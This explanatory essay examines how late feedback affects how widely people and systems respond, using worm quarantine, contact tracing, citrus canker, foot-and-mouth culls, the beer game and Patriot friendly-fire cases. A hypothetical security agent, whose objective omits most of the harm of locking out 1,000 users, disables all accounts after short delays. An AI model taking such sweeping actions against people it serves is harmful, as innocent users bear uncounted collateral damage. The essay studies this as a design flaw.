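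When the uncertainty is about where to act, guarding against the worst case leads to a wide action. Barlevy describes a hiker in a dense forest, one mile from a long straight road, who has forgotten which way the road lies. If the hiker remembered the direction, a one-mile walk would be enough. Without it, the route with the shortest worst case, which John Isbell found in 1957, can take up to 6.4 miles. A hiker who wanted to minimise the average distance would take a different route.

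Central bankers have sometimes waited and sometimes acted forcefully. Jefferson (2024), in *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*, recalls that in the late 1990s Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan repeatedly persuaded colleagues to wait for one more meeting before raising rates. In late 2008, by contrast, the Federal Reserve quickly cut its rate almost to zero. Jefferson says one reason was that rates might then stay at their lower limit for a long time, leaving less room to act later. Both times, the Federal Reserve adjusted the strength of a tool that already affects the whole economy, so neither case is evidence about action radius.

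### The value of waiting

An irreversible action should meet a higher standard than a simple comparison of benefits and drawbacks. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that keeping a choice open has a value of its own when better information is coming, and that an irreversible action destroys this value.

Suppose felling an olive grove costs 60, and a disease that would cost 100 if left alone is present with probability 0.7. Felling now looks better than leaving the grove alone, which costs 70 on average. But suppose a laboratory test will show in a week whether the disease is present, and waiting adds 10 to the cost if it is. An owner who waits fells the grove only if the test is positive, so the average cost is 0.7 × (60 + 10) = 49. Waiting is the best choice as long as the added cost stays below about 26.

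Waiting has value only if the feedback arrives in time. If the laboratory takes six months and the disease spreads to neighbouring groves in the meantime, the extra damage may be far more than 26. The spread may also be irreversible, and then the owner has to weigh one permanent loss against another. Waiting offers much less benefit when the action is easy to undo, such as a lockout that the company can lift within minutes.

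### An illustrative model with three options

A simple model can combine these considerations by giving each option a cost. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. The security agent has received an alarm about an intruder and has three options. The intrusion is real with probability p and costs L if the agent fails to stop it. The average costs of the options are

- doing nothing: pL
- the targeted action: Ct + pL(1 − e^(−λτ))
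- the wide action: Cb

The targeted action costs Ct whether or not it works. It works with probability e^(−λτ) after a delay of τ, where λ is the rate at which intruders move out of reach. The wide action always works and costs Cb, including collateral damage.

Let p = 0.5 and L = 200, so the expected loss from doing nothing is 100. Let Ct = 1, and let λ = 0.1 per minute, so the targeted action's chance of success halves about every seven minutes. The table compares a wide action that costs 21 with one that costs 150.

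| Response delay in minutes | Average cost of the targeted action | Best option if the wide action costs 21 | Best option if the wide action costs 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | targeted | targeted |
| 2 | 19.1 | targeted | targeted |
| 3 | 26.9 | wide | targeted |
| 10 | 64.2 | wide | targeted |
| 30 | 96.0 | wide | targeted |
| 60 | 100.8 | wide | nothing |

If the wide action costs 21, it becomes the best option once the delay passes 2.2 minutes, because the targeted action's chance of success has then fallen to 80% and its average cost has reached 1 + 20 = 21. If the wide action costs 150, it is never the best option, because doing nothing costs only 100. The targeted action is then best for delays of up to 46 minutes. At 46 minutes its chance of success is only 1%, so it prevents an average loss of 1, which equals its own cost. For longer delays, the agent should do nothing.

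So a long delay always makes the targeted action worthless in this model, but what should replace it depends on whether Cb is smaller than pL. The delay only determines when the switch happens. If intruders moved twice as fast, the switch to the wide action would come after 1.1 minutes and the switch to doing nothing after 23 minutes.

A wide action can also come too late, as the filters against the Slammer worm did. Suppose the wide action with a loss of 21 also becomes less reliable with delay, but ten times more slowly than the targeted one. The targeted action is then best for delays of up to 2.6 minutes, the wide action for delays between 2.6 and 156 minutes, and no action for longer delays.

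Meteorologists use a simpler version of this model, called the cost-loss model, to decide when to act on a weather warning. A fruit grower can pay C to heat an orchard overnight, or risk losing a crop worth L to frost. Heating is worthwhile if the probability of frost is greater than C/L. The three-option model applies the same rule to the choice between the wide action and doing nothing. With L = 200, a wide action that costs 21 is better than doing nothing if the probability of an intrusion is above 10.5%. If the action costs 150, the probability must be above 75%.

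The cost-loss model leads to a similar conclusion about old information. As a forecast gets older, it becomes less useful for predicting frost tonight, until the grower can rely only on the usual frequency of frost for the time of year. The grower should then heat every night if heating is cheap and never if it is expensive. The three-option model adds the targeted action, a cheap form of protection that works only while the information is fresh.

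### When the system doesn't count the whole cost

The fruit grower pays for the heating and owns the crop, so the grower has good reason to estimate both the cost of heating and the value of the crop accurately. When a security agent locks out 1,000 people, the lost afternoon of work falls on them. The agent's designers may have told it to consider the cost of unlocking the accounts afterwards but not the lost work.

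Suppose a lockout leads to 150 units of harm, but the agent's objective includes only 21 of them. The agent then locks everyone out whenever the delay exceeds 2.2 minutes, though it would never do so if its objective included the full harm. At a delay of three minutes, the lockout leads to 150 units of harm, whereas the targeted action would have led to about 27 on average. At a delay of an hour, the best option is to do nothing, and the lockout leads to 50 more units of harm than that.

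The agent's reasoning is correct given its objective, and the missing 129 matter because of the delay. If the objective included 90 of the 150, the agent would still make the mistake of switching to the lockout, but later, after 22 minutes. If it included 100 or more, the agent would never switch.

Overestimating the danger has a similar effect. Suppose the objective includes the full 150, but the agent is certain that every alarm is real when only half are. It then expects an average loss of 200 from doing nothing and switches to the lockout after about 14 minutes. An agent that takes a missing reply as proof of an attack could make this mistake even if its objective included every loss.

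Both faults are easy to miss in testing. With a delay of one minute, an agent that counts the lockout as 21 and one that counts it as 150 both disable the single account. A company that tested them only with fast feedback would see no difference.

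## How much wider must a response be when it comes late?

The three-option model used invented numbers, but researchers have studied the same choice between speed and width for computer worms, epidemics and crop diseases. Most of their figures come from simulations, where they can change the delay and width of a response separately. In real outbreaks the two have often changed together, which makes their effects hard to tell apart.

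### Blocking machines or blocking a message

Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, simulated a worm modelled on Code Red. The internet's 4.3 billion addresses include 360,000 vulnerable machines, and each infected machine tries ten random addresses a second. About one attempt in 12,000 reaches a vulnerable machine, so an infected machine takes about 20 minutes on average to infect another.

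The simulation compares two defences, a blacklist and a content filter. The blacklist names infected machines, and all other machines ignore their traffic. The content filter blocks any message containing the worm's signature, a piece of data that identifies the worm, regardless of which machine sent it. The researchers varied the reaction time, which covers detecting the infection, spreading the news and switching on the defence. They called a defence completely effective if, with 95% certainty, the worm infected at most 1% of the vulnerable machines within 24 hours.

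The blacklist met this standard only with a reaction time under 20 minutes, which is how long an infected machine takes to find a victim. If the reaction takes 30 minutes, each infected machine infects about 1.5 others before it is blacklisted, and the worm keeps spreading. If it takes two hours or more, the worm infects every vulnerable machine within a day.

The content filter worked with reaction times of up to two hours, six times as long. The worm spreads freely until the filter starts and then stops everywhere at once, so the filter only has to start before the worm reaches 3,600 machines.

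The blacklist is a targeted action, and it fails as such actions usually do after a delay, because the worm has spread to machines that are not yet on the list. The filter works without a list of infected machines because it matches the worm's signature, which stays the same from the first copy to the last. A worm that rewrites itself with every copy could remove this advantage. In the extreme case, every infected machine would need its own signature, and the filter would do no better than the blacklist.

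Faster worms leave less time for both defences. If each infected machine tries 100 addresses a second, the blacklist must start within 3 minutes, and the filter within 18, to hold the worm to 10% of vulnerable machines. (Elsewhere the paper gives 18 minutes for holding it to 1%, but that seems too long, since a worm ten times as fast should cut the two-hour deadline to about 12 minutes.) At 1,000 addresses a second, even the filter must start within 2 minutes.

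These figures assume that the filter protects every machine. Moore and colleagues also placed filters on a map of the internet as it was in July 2001. Against the slower worm, with a two-hour reaction, filters at the 40 largest network providers kept infections below 5%. With filters at the borders of three quarters of customer networks instead, the worm still infected over 25% of the vulnerable machines. Filters work better at large providers because those providers carry other networks' traffic as well as their own.

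Filters at the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18% when the worm tried 100 addresses a second, even if they reacted in under a second. Those filters cover about 99% of the paths between vulnerable machines. Without them, an infected machine would find a new victim every two minutes. It still finds one about every three hours over the remaining 1% of paths, which is enough for the worm to multiply many times in a day. A faster reaction can't make up for the uncovered paths, so a response to a fast worm has to be wide even when it is immediate.

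### Wide coverage with little collateral cost

In the ideal case, the content filter acts on the traffic of every machine on the internet, while the blacklist acts only on machines the system believes are infected. The filter therefore has by far the larger action radius, but it may well do less harm, because a good signature matches almost nothing except the worm. The blacklist discards everything a listed machine sends, including web pages that people want to read, and a false alarm cuts off a healthy machine.

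Network operators faced a similar choice during the real Code Red outbreak. The worm travelled through the port that carries web pages. Some operators indiscriminately blocked all incoming traffic to that port across their whole network, which also made their public websites unreachable. Others protected their whole network with a Cisco router feature that searched each message for particular strings of text, which blocked the worm but let visitors keep using the sites.

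A system can act everywhere without harming everyone only if the hazard always has some feature that harmless things lack, such as the Slammer worm's use of a rarely used port. In the example of the company with 1,000 accounts, the security agent could block all logins from the intruder's computer. This would affect hardly anyone else and would work whichever accounts the intruder held, at least until the intruder changed computers.

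### Contact tracing and the measures it replaces

A laboratory test can identify a virus, but only in one person at a time and often days after infection. Health services therefore use contact tracing. They ask an infected person about recent contacts, then test or quarantine those people. Kretzschmar, Rozhnova and colleagues (2020) simulated this process in *Impact of delays on effectiveness of contact tracing strategies for COVID-19*, varying both the delays and the share of contacts that tracers find.

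Their simulation starts from a population that already practises physical distancing, with 40% fewer close contacts and 70% fewer casual ones than usual. Distancing lowers the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects, from 2.5 to 1.2. An epidemic shrinks only if this number is below 1.

If 80% of people with symptoms get a test result at once, and tracers immediately find 80% of their contacts, the reproduction number falls to 0.8. If people get their results three or more days after their symptoms begin, even instantly tracing every contact can't bring it below 1. Kretzschmar and colleagues assume that about 40% of transmission happens before symptoms appear, so tracers have little time.

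The table gives the share of onward infections that the response prevents for each diagnosed person, if tracers find 80% of infected contacts.

| Days from symptoms to test result | Isolating the patient only | Tracing contacts three days later | Tracing contacts at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.4% | 62.4% | 79.9% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 47.3% | 68.5% |
| 3 | 14.2% | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 5.9% | 18.4% |
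| 7 | 0.5% | 0.7% | 4.9% |

Distancing is the wide action in this model because it restricts healthy and infected people alike. The model does not simulate a government that tightens distancing when tracing fails, but its results indicate how much distancing would be needed. Fast tracing lowers the reproduction number by about 30%, enough to control an epidemic with a reproduction number of up to 1.4. Conventional tracing, which takes four days to get a test result and three more to reach contacts, lowers it by only 2.5%, so distancing would have to bring the number down to about 1.03 by itself, rather than to 1.4.

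Speed can also make up for low coverage. In the simulation, a phone app that only 20% of people use can link just 4% of contacts, because both people must have it, yet it lowers the reproduction number by 17.6%. The comparison favours the app, since Kretzschmar and colleagues assume that it also removes the four-day wait for a test. The systematic review *Comparative effectiveness of contact tracing interventions* also concludes that faster tracing may let health services trace fewer contacts or shorten quarantines.

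An accident in England in September and October 2020 provided a rare test outside a simulation, when 15,861 positive test results failed to reach the national contact tracing system on time. Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, compared these cases with 43,742 others from about the same days. Tracers completed the delayed cases an average of six days after the test, compared with three days for the others. Which cases were late was a matter of chance, so the delay was the main difference between the groups, although tracers also completed tracing for a smaller share of the patients' contacts in the delayed group (51%, against 58%).

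The effect was smaller than an earlier model had suggested, which was up to a third more infections and 30 to 40% more deaths. Findlater and colleagues found no clear difference in hospital admissions or deaths, although deaths were too rare to rule out a small effect. There was some extra transmission outside households. Of the people whom the patients' contacts had met outside the home, 7.9% became infected in the delayed group and 5.9% in the other.

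The small effect may be consistent with Kretzschmar and colleagues' model. The patients themselves received their results on time and could isolate, and tracing was already slow in the comparison group. Delaying a targeted response further makes little difference when it is already late. In the table, once the test result takes three days and tracing another three, giving up tracing altogether lowers the share of infections prevented only from 21.0% to 14.2%.

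Better evidence is scarce. The review *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19* found 14 observational studies that linked tracing with better control of the disease, but rated the certainty of their evidence as very low. The 18 modelling studies it covered all found that prompt and thorough tracing could stop the spread, but slower tracing could only reduce it.

### The 1,900-foot rule

Florida's campaign against citrus canker used a rule that explicitly linked the felling radius to delay. When inspectors found the disease in Miami in 1995, the state began to fell every infected tree and every other citrus tree within 125 feet (38 metres). Gottwald, Graham and Schubert (2002) explain in *Citrus canker* that this distance came from measurements in Argentina, where rainstorms had carried the bacterium up to 32 metres.

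The disease continued to spread, and in 1998 researchers began to study whether the rule suited Florida's cities and weather. They surveyed 18,769 trees in residential gardens in five areas of Miami, estimated when each diseased tree had become infected, and measured its distance from trees infected earlier. They repeated this for periods of 30, 60, 90 and 120 days, to match possible intervals between inspections. Over the first four 30-day periods, the greatest distance the disease spread ranged from 12 to 3,474 metres. *Geo-referenced spatiotemporal analysis of the urban citrus canker epidemic in Florida* (2002) notes that these distances are probably underestimates, because the researchers always measured to the nearest earlier infection.

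A group of scientists, regulators and growers then chose a radius of 1,900 feet (579 metres), meant to include most of the new infections that one diseased tree could cause in 30 days. The new circle covers about one square kilometre, 231 times the area of the old one.

The circle grew mainly because the old rule had underestimated how far the disease spreads in a Florida storm, rather than because the delay had grown. Officials also tried to shorten the delay by setting up a grid of trees to inspect every 30 days, according to *Scientific and practical aspects of the eradication programme against Xanthomonas axonopodis* (2001), a report from the European and Mediterranean Plant Protection Organization (EPPO). The wider radius was not tested against a comparison area where officials kept the old one.

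The new radius may also have been too small for the actual delay. It allowed for 30 days of spread, but the Miami study found that the disease was most visible to inspectors 107 days after a storm. A single storm could carry the bacterium far beyond any practical circle. Gottwald and colleagues describe a storm in January 1996 after which the disease turned up 10 to 11 kilometres to the north-east.

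Most of the trees condemned under the rule had no visible disease. In Broward County gardens, the Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services counted 42,624 infected trees and 138,251 exposed ones, about three for each infected tree. Some of the exposed trees must have had infections that inspectors could not yet see, so the number of healthy trees lost is uncertain.

Homeowners' lawsuits added to the delay. The National Research Council's *Strategic Planning for the Florida Citrus Industry* (2010) reports that a judge stopped the felling of exposed trees before the 1,900-foot rule existed, and that the disease spread quickly during the pause. Adams (2016) counts two more 18-month gaps between 2000 and 2004, when courts barred the state from felling healthy residential trees within 1,900 feet of an infected one. The bacterium built up largely unnoticed in gardens, and four hurricanes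 in 2004 carried it into commercial groves. The state then marked 80,000 acres (about 320 square kilometres) of commercial citrus for destruction.

A wide response can therefore cause delay as well as result from it. Felling apparently healthy trees led to lawsuits, the lawsuits allowed the disease to spread, and the state then had to fell more trees. It is harder to judge how much the courts contributed to the final failure. According to *Citrus Canker*, a web page from the US plant health agency APHIS, the storms of 2004 and 2005 made eradication impossible. The agency abandoned the 1,900-foot rule on 10 January 2006. By then, according to Scott (2015), the campaign had removed at least ten million trees at a cost of about $1 billion.

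### Which kind of delay widens the best radius?

In their citrus canker model, Cunniffe and colleagues could vary both the delay and the radius. They simulated 2,000 trees in a square two kilometres across, ran 10,000 epidemics for radii from 0 to 500 metres, and counted every tree lost to the disease or the felling. Felling within a small radius misses infected trees without symptoms and lets the disease escape, while felling within a large one destroys many healthy trees unnecessarily. The best radius in a typical run was 159 metres, with 132 trees lost. This is well below Florida's 579 metres, but the simulated disease spreads more slowly than the real one did in Miami.

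Officials who want to guard against an unusually bad outbreak should choose a larger circle. A radius of 194 metres raises the loss in a typical run from 132 trees to 149, but lowers the loss in a bad run (only 5% are worse) from 309 to 271.

The best felling radius grows if inspectors visit less often or if felling takes longer to begin after detection. Both delays give the disease more time to spread from each tree that inspectors find. Wider felling only partly compensates, because more trees are lost even at the best radius.

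If the campaign starts late, when the disease has already reached more trees, the best radius hardly changes, but the campaign has to fell many more circles of trees. When 2.5% of the trees are infected at the start, scattered at random, even the best radius leads to the loss of about 80% of all trees. The width of a response can reasonably be measured by the radius or by the total number of trees felled, but in this model only the total depends strongly on how late the campaign starts.

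Hyatt‐Twynam and colleagues found in simulations that choosing which trees to fell by their individual risk works better than using any fixed radius. The advantage shrinks if the model of how the disease spreads is inaccurate.

### When extra width achieves little

Severns and Mundt (2022), in *Delays in Epidemic Outbreak Control Cost Disproportionately Large Treatment Footprints to Offset*, tested the trade-off in wheat fields in Oregon. They infected squares of wheat 1.5 metres across with stripe rust, a fungus whose spores travel on the wind. About 18, 20 or 24 days later, they sprayed the wheat with a mixture that killed both the fungus and the plants. Infected plants begin to release spores after about 16 days. The spray covered either the infected square alone or a square three or five times as wide. Each of the nine combinations of delay and width was tested on four plots, and four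 more were left untreated for comparison.

Timing had a strong effect on the final epidemic, but the width of the sprayed area had no statistically significant effect. Spraying on about day 24 made no measurable difference, even over 25 times the area of the original square. The researchers estimated that the infected plants had released about 85% of their spores by then, compared with 10% by day 18. Uneven growth between plots made the results noisy, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit from wider spraying. In the accompanying simulations, wider spraying did help, but much less than spraying earlier.

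Severns and Mundt also simulated what it would take to eradicate the disease. On day 18, treating a circle with a radius of about 100 metres would eradicate it in only 3% of outbreaks. On day 24, the radius would have to exceed one kilometre. The comparison is rough because the paper doesn't report how often the larger circle would succeed, but the six-day delay multiplied the radius by about ten and the area by about a hundred.

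That is faster growth than the square law predicts for a fleeing submarine. The delay, counted from the first release of spores, rose from two days to eight, which would make the submarine's circle four times as wide and its area 16 times as large. Rust spores have no fixed top speed. Most land close by, but a few travel very far, and more do so as the infected plants release more spores.

Widening the treated circle appears more useful if researchers count disease across the whole field, including inside the circle. By that measure, a very large circle could make up for a late start in the simulations, but it did so by killing the wheat on which the fungus would have grown. Outside the circle, where living plants remained, extra width did little to make up for a delay. An automated system makes the same mistake if it counts the remaining hazard but not the collateral damage, like the security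 agent whose objective left out most of the harm from a lockout.

### The foot-and-mouth cull

Severns and Mundt liken treating only the infected square of wheat in their experiment to culling infected farms, and treating the wheat around it to culling neighbouring farms. Britain culled both infected and neighbouring farms during its 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic. The government aimed to slaughter livestock on an infected farm within 24 hours of a report, and on neighbouring farms within 48 hours, whether or not the animals there were sick. Britain slaughtered more than six million animals over the whole epidemic.

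The case for culling neighbouring farms rested on simulations in which epidemiologists varied the speed and width of the cull. Prompt slaughter on infected farms slowed the simulated epidemic but did not stop it. One reason to expect this is that farms can pass on the virus before anyone notices it. Severns and Mundt cite estimates that 5 to 10% of the animals on a farm are infected at first, but that 10 to 30% must be infected before the disease is detected.

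The veterinary scientist Paul Kitching and colleagues objected in 2006 that nobody had validated the models that drove the policy. They favoured the traditional approach of quickly finding and slaughtering infected animals and any others that might have been in contact with them. Critics also noted that new cases peaked at around the time the cull of neighbouring farms began, too early for that cull to explain the decline. In 2009 Michael Tildesley and colleagues simulated the epidemic again and found that culling neighbouring farms reduced the total number of farms that lost livestock, even counting those culled as a precaution.

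The history of the epidemic can't settle the dispute, because the government sped up slaughter on infected farms and widened the cull at about the same time. Simulations can separate the two changes, but the answer depends on assumptions about how far the virus travels and how infectious a farm is before anyone reports the infection.

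## What do people do when feedback comes late?

Governments fighting an epidemic usually change several things at once, which makes the effect of delay hard to isolate. Psychologists can isolate it by having people manage a simulated forest fire or brewery and changing only the delays. Most of their experiments measure how well people cope with delay, and only a few record how broadly people act. Military writers take the simpler view that the faster side wins.

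### Boyd's loop and the delays it leaves out

Boyd's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* includes a diagram of the observe-orient-decide-act loop that gives the most detail to orientation, the step in which a person combines new information with previous experience, cultural traditions and genetic heritage. The diagram labels a decision a "hypothesis" and an action a "test", and arrows lead from both back to observation. Another arrow runs directly from orientation to action, showing that a well-trained pilot can act without making a separate decision.

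In the popular reading of the loop, the side that completes it faster wins because its speed increases the opponent's observation age, so the opponent is always reacting to a situation that has already changed. This makes sense for two fighter pilots, who can see the result of a turn almost at once.

The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer objected in 2005 that Boyd's loop leaves out the delays between giving an order and seeing its result. The diagram has a feedback arrow from action to observation but doesn't show how long that feedback takes. Brehmer's revision, the "dynamic OODA loop", adds the activity an order starts, the effects of that activity and the sensors that report those effects. A commander who decides faster shortens only one part of this longer loop. In the earlier example, the security agent took two hours and ten minutes to respond, but the manager's approval took only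 five of those minutes, so an instant decision would have saved less than 4% of the delay. A commander who decides again before the first order has had a visible effect may also repeat it unnecessarily.

In *Heuristics in dynamic decision making*, Brehmer and Elg distinguish three kinds of delay. Suppose the owner of a cold house turns up the heating. The radiators stay cold for ten minutes (dead time), and the rooms then take an hour to warm up (the time constant). If the owner is away and gets a temperature report once a day, there is also an information delay. All three feel like waiting to the owner, but they call for different remedies. To deal with a time constant, a person must act on how things will be when the action takes effect. With an information delay, it may be better to let somebody in the house control the heating.

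### Sending too many fire engines

Brehmer studied these delays with a firefighting game. The player is a fire chief who sees a map of a forest, 18 squares by 18, and sends up to eight units to fight fires. Fire spreads with the wind while the units travel, so a fire that one unit could put out now may need several by the time they arrive.

In *Achieving what cannot be done*, Brehmer and Nählinder tested how precisely people allow for this. Ten students each fought 28 fires. Fires that started close to the units needed one unit, while those that started five or six squares away needed four. A spotter plane reported every fire accurately and immediately, so the only delay was the time the units took to travel and put out the fire. Some rounds had a second fire, which gave the students a reason to keep units in reserve.

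The players sent an average of 3.2 units to the close fires, about three times as many as necessary, and 4.2 to the distant ones. Extra units in the same square did not put out a fire any faster. The players lost one square of forest to each close fire, the best possible result, but 5.7 to each distant one. They would have lost four to each distant fire if they had left the units at their starting positions and then sent them to the right places. So they sent enough units to the distant fires but often to the wrong squares.

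The players responded widely even when the delay was short, so these numbers are only weak evidence that delay widened the response. The distant fires needed four times as many units as the close ones, but the players sent only about 30% more. The comparison is also imperfect because the players moved nearly all their units in the 40 seconds before each fire began, which changed the distances.

In a second experiment, with 40 students, Brehmer and Nählinder displayed the running cost of using the units. Players who could not move their units in advance did not distinguish between fires that needed one unit and fires that needed four. Brehmer and Elg later gave 46 students 60 practice fires, each needing one or two units, and showed them the correct solution after each mistake. The students still failed to learn how the delay affected the number of units required. They tended to send more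 than the minimum, which Brehmer and Elg call "better safe than sorry".

Sending too many units can be a reasonable choice. An unnecessary fire engine uses some fuel and is unavailable for the next fire, whereas sending one too few may let the forest burn. As in the model with three options, a wide action is attractive when the resources it uses are worth little compared with the possible loss. Here it also does little harm, since the extra units don't damage healthy trees. The players' mistake was to send nearly the same number whether or not the delay made extra units necessary.

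### When the reports are late

When reports arrive late, the fire chief no longer knows what the units are doing or how far the fire has spread. Brehmer and Nählinder say that players in earlier studies quickly learned to respond "rapidly and massively" when they could watch the units travel, but had considerable trouble with dead time and delayed reports. They suggest this is because people can see a unit travelling but have to infer that a report is out of date.

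One of those earlier studies, which Brehmer published with Robert Allard in 1991, compared prompt and delayed reports from the units. The delay made the players much worse at controlling the fires. They could have compensated by giving the local units more freedom to fight fires on their own initiative, since a unit beside a fire knows where the fire is even if its report takes a long time to reach headquarters. But the players did not use this option more when reports were late.

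That failure matters for action radius because a unit with current information can act narrowly when headquarters can't. But headquarters can keep decisions to itself without choosing a wider action. For example, a fire chief relying on an old report can send one unit to the wrong place, which is still a narrow action.

### The beer game

In the beer distribution game, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed to teach management students, late feedback leads people to repeat an action that is already under way. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week they fill incoming orders from their stock of beer and order more from the next player up the chain, except the factory, which brews its own. Both the orders and the beer take time to arrive.

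Sterman's 1987 working paper *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, published as a journal article in 1989, analysed 11 games with 44 players, including students and senior executives. Each case of beer in stock cost a player 50 cents a week, and each case owed to a customer cost a dollar. Customers bought four cases a week at first and eight from the fifth week onwards. Only the retailer could see these purchases, and the players were not allowed to discuss them.

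That single increase drove factory orders to an average peak of 32 cases a week, four times what customers were buying. The players first ran out of beer, with unfilled orders reaching an average of 35 cases, and then built up too much, with stock peaking at an average of 40 cases. The teams' costs were ten times what they could have been under a simple ordering rule that used the same information.

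Sterman explains the cause with a hungry diner who orders another meal whenever a waiter passes. The diner stops ordering only when the first meal arrives, and by then many more are on their way. In the beer game, players who are short of stock order more beer, see no improvement the next week, and order more again.

To measure this, Sterman fitted the following rule to each player's orders:

order = expected sales + α(T − S − βL)

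If the result is negative, the player orders nothing. Here S is the stock, L is the beer ordered but not yet delivered, and β is the fraction of L that the player takes into account. T is the target for S + βL, and the player corrects a fraction α of the gap each week. β ranges from 0, for a player who forgets an order until it arrives, to 1, for a player who counts all the beer on its way. The average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players had a value above two thirds.

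The factory manager in a team called Grizzly ignored the beer already on its way (β = 0) and ordered about two thirds of the missing beer each week (α = 0.65). The manager's orders peaked at 50 cases a week, and the factory's stock later reached 69 cases. The factory manager in another team, Suds, counted all the beer on its way and corrected 35% of the gap each week. The distributor's orders to the Suds factory rose to 50 cases a week, but the factory's own orders varied less than the orders it received.

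The best strategy was to remember every outstanding order (β = 1), which lets a player correct the whole gap at once (α = 1). A Smith predictor gives a controller the same advantage.

### A four-week delivery

A simplified example shows how fast repeated orders accumulate. A shop sells four cases a week and wants to keep 12 in stock, but an accident leaves it with four, which is eight too few. Deliveries take four weeks, though a regular order of four cases still arrives each week and replaces what the shop sells. The table shows what the owner orders beyond this regular order when trying to correct the whole shortage each week.

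| Week | Extra order if the owner ignores beer on its way | Extra order if the owner counts 34% of it | Extra order if the owner counts all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 5.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 19.1 | 8 |
| Stock in week 8 | 36 | 23.1 | 12 |

The first extra delivery arrives in week 5 and fixes the shortage. An owner who ignored the beer already on its way then receives another 24 extra cases over the next three weeks, which brings the stock to three times the target. The owner stops ordering but takes just as long to notice the effect, and the shop has no beer by week 18. Delay produces this kind of oscillation in a controller that reacts too strongly.

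The owner places the same type of order with the same supplier each time. None of the orders is a wide action, and each would be the right size on its own. The owner's mistake is counting the same shortage four times. By contrast, a fire chief who sends four units at once to a small fire has chosen one response that is too wide.

Repeated corrections can still add up to a wide action if each one affects something new. Suppose the security agent disables the 50 accounts most likely to contain the intruder, and it takes four hours to find out whether this worked. If the agent disables another 50 every hour while it waits, it will have disabled 200 by the time the first result arrives, even if the first 50 were enough. Repeating the command to disable the same account does no further harm. If an incident report gives only the final number of affected accounts, readers can't tell whether the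 agent made four separate corrections or chose to disable 200 accounts at the start.

### Do people learn?

After the beer game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had ordered. Most drew a large rise followed by a collapse, although real demand had risen once and then stayed constant. They blamed the customers for swings that the players themselves had caused. This makes the game hard to learn from, because a player who blames unpredictable customers will try to forecast demand better and continue to ignore beer that has been ordered but hasn't arrived.

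More information doesn't entirely solve the problem. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory*, told players how likely each level of customer demand was and removed other ordinary business reasons for uneven orders. Swings in orders still grew along the supply chain. Even when players could see one another's stock, they gave too little weight to orders they had placed but not yet received.

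Practice appears to help. In two experiments, Fu and Gonzalez found that people's performance in the beer game improved significantly with repeated play. Sterman's results therefore describe what inexperienced players tend to do, and don't establish that people can't manage delays.

Longer delays don't always make people perform worse either. Diehl (1989), in *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, asked participants to adjust a factory's production as sales varied. Their decisions also affected sales, and Diehl varied the strength and delay of this side effect. Nine people completed all 13 versions. A score of 1 meant a player had matched the lowest possible cost. Stronger side effects lowered the scores, but the length of the delay made no measurable difference. In the versions with a side effect, scores averaged about 0.55 with no delay, 0.55 with a delay of two periods and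 0.53 with four.

With only nine participants, Diehl could easily have missed a modest effect. The delay also applied only to the side effect on sales, whereas the beer game delays the beer that players are waiting for. Diehl and Sterman (1995) continued this research in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* and found that longer delays did harm performance. Participants in both studies controlled a single production rate, so they could act too strongly or too weakly but could not choose between a narrow action and a wide one.

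### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, crews of the US Army's Patriot air defence system sometimes had only a few seconds or minutes to decide whether to fire a missile. Players in laboratory experiments can take about as long over a decision, but nobody is hurt. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on the night of 22–23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing all three people on board.

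The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that a Patriot system had classified a Tornado aircraft returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading for the battery. The Patriot crew sent an electronic request for identification and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

The board found that the criteria for classifying something as an anti-radiation missile were too broad, because they covered the many types in use around the world when the crew needed protection only from those Iraq might have. The training taught crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but did not focus on threats specific to Iraq or on recognising false alarms.

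There were several other causes. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery lacked some of the codes it needed to identify friendly aircraft. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a limited picture of the surrounding airspace. The board also criticised the rules of engagement and the arrangements for routing aircraft through the area.

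In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its review of the Patriot's performance in the war. The board described the system as largely automatic, a design suited to heavy missile attacks, and recommended giving operators more control. It also criticised the identification equipment and the poor exchange of information between air defence units. During the war, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile, even a small rate of false alarms could be deadly. One such false alarm occurred when the Patriot system mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile.

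The two shootings do not fit the hypothesis that old observations lead to wide actions well. The radar was tracking the Tornado as it approached, so the crew had current information about its position, but they lacked time and reliable information about what they were tracking. Each engagement also targeted a single object. The classification rule was wide, because it applied to every aircraft that flew near a battery and could endanger any whose flight path resembled a missile's.

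The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so reacting faster would not have saved it. Crews learn to fire early because waiting is much riskier when the object really is a missile. In Boyd's terms, this crew got through the loop quickly enough, but the failure was in orientation, where broad rules and a missing reply made a friendly aircraft look like a missile.

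### What would count as evidence of widening?

Experiments with people give much stronger evidence that they misjudge delay than that delay makes them act more widely. The evidence of misjudgment is particularly strong in the beer game, where Sterman could estimate how much each player neglected the orders already on their way. The firefighting game comes closer to testing whether delay makes people act more widely, but its players sent too many units even when the delay was short, and they increased the number far less than a longer delay required.

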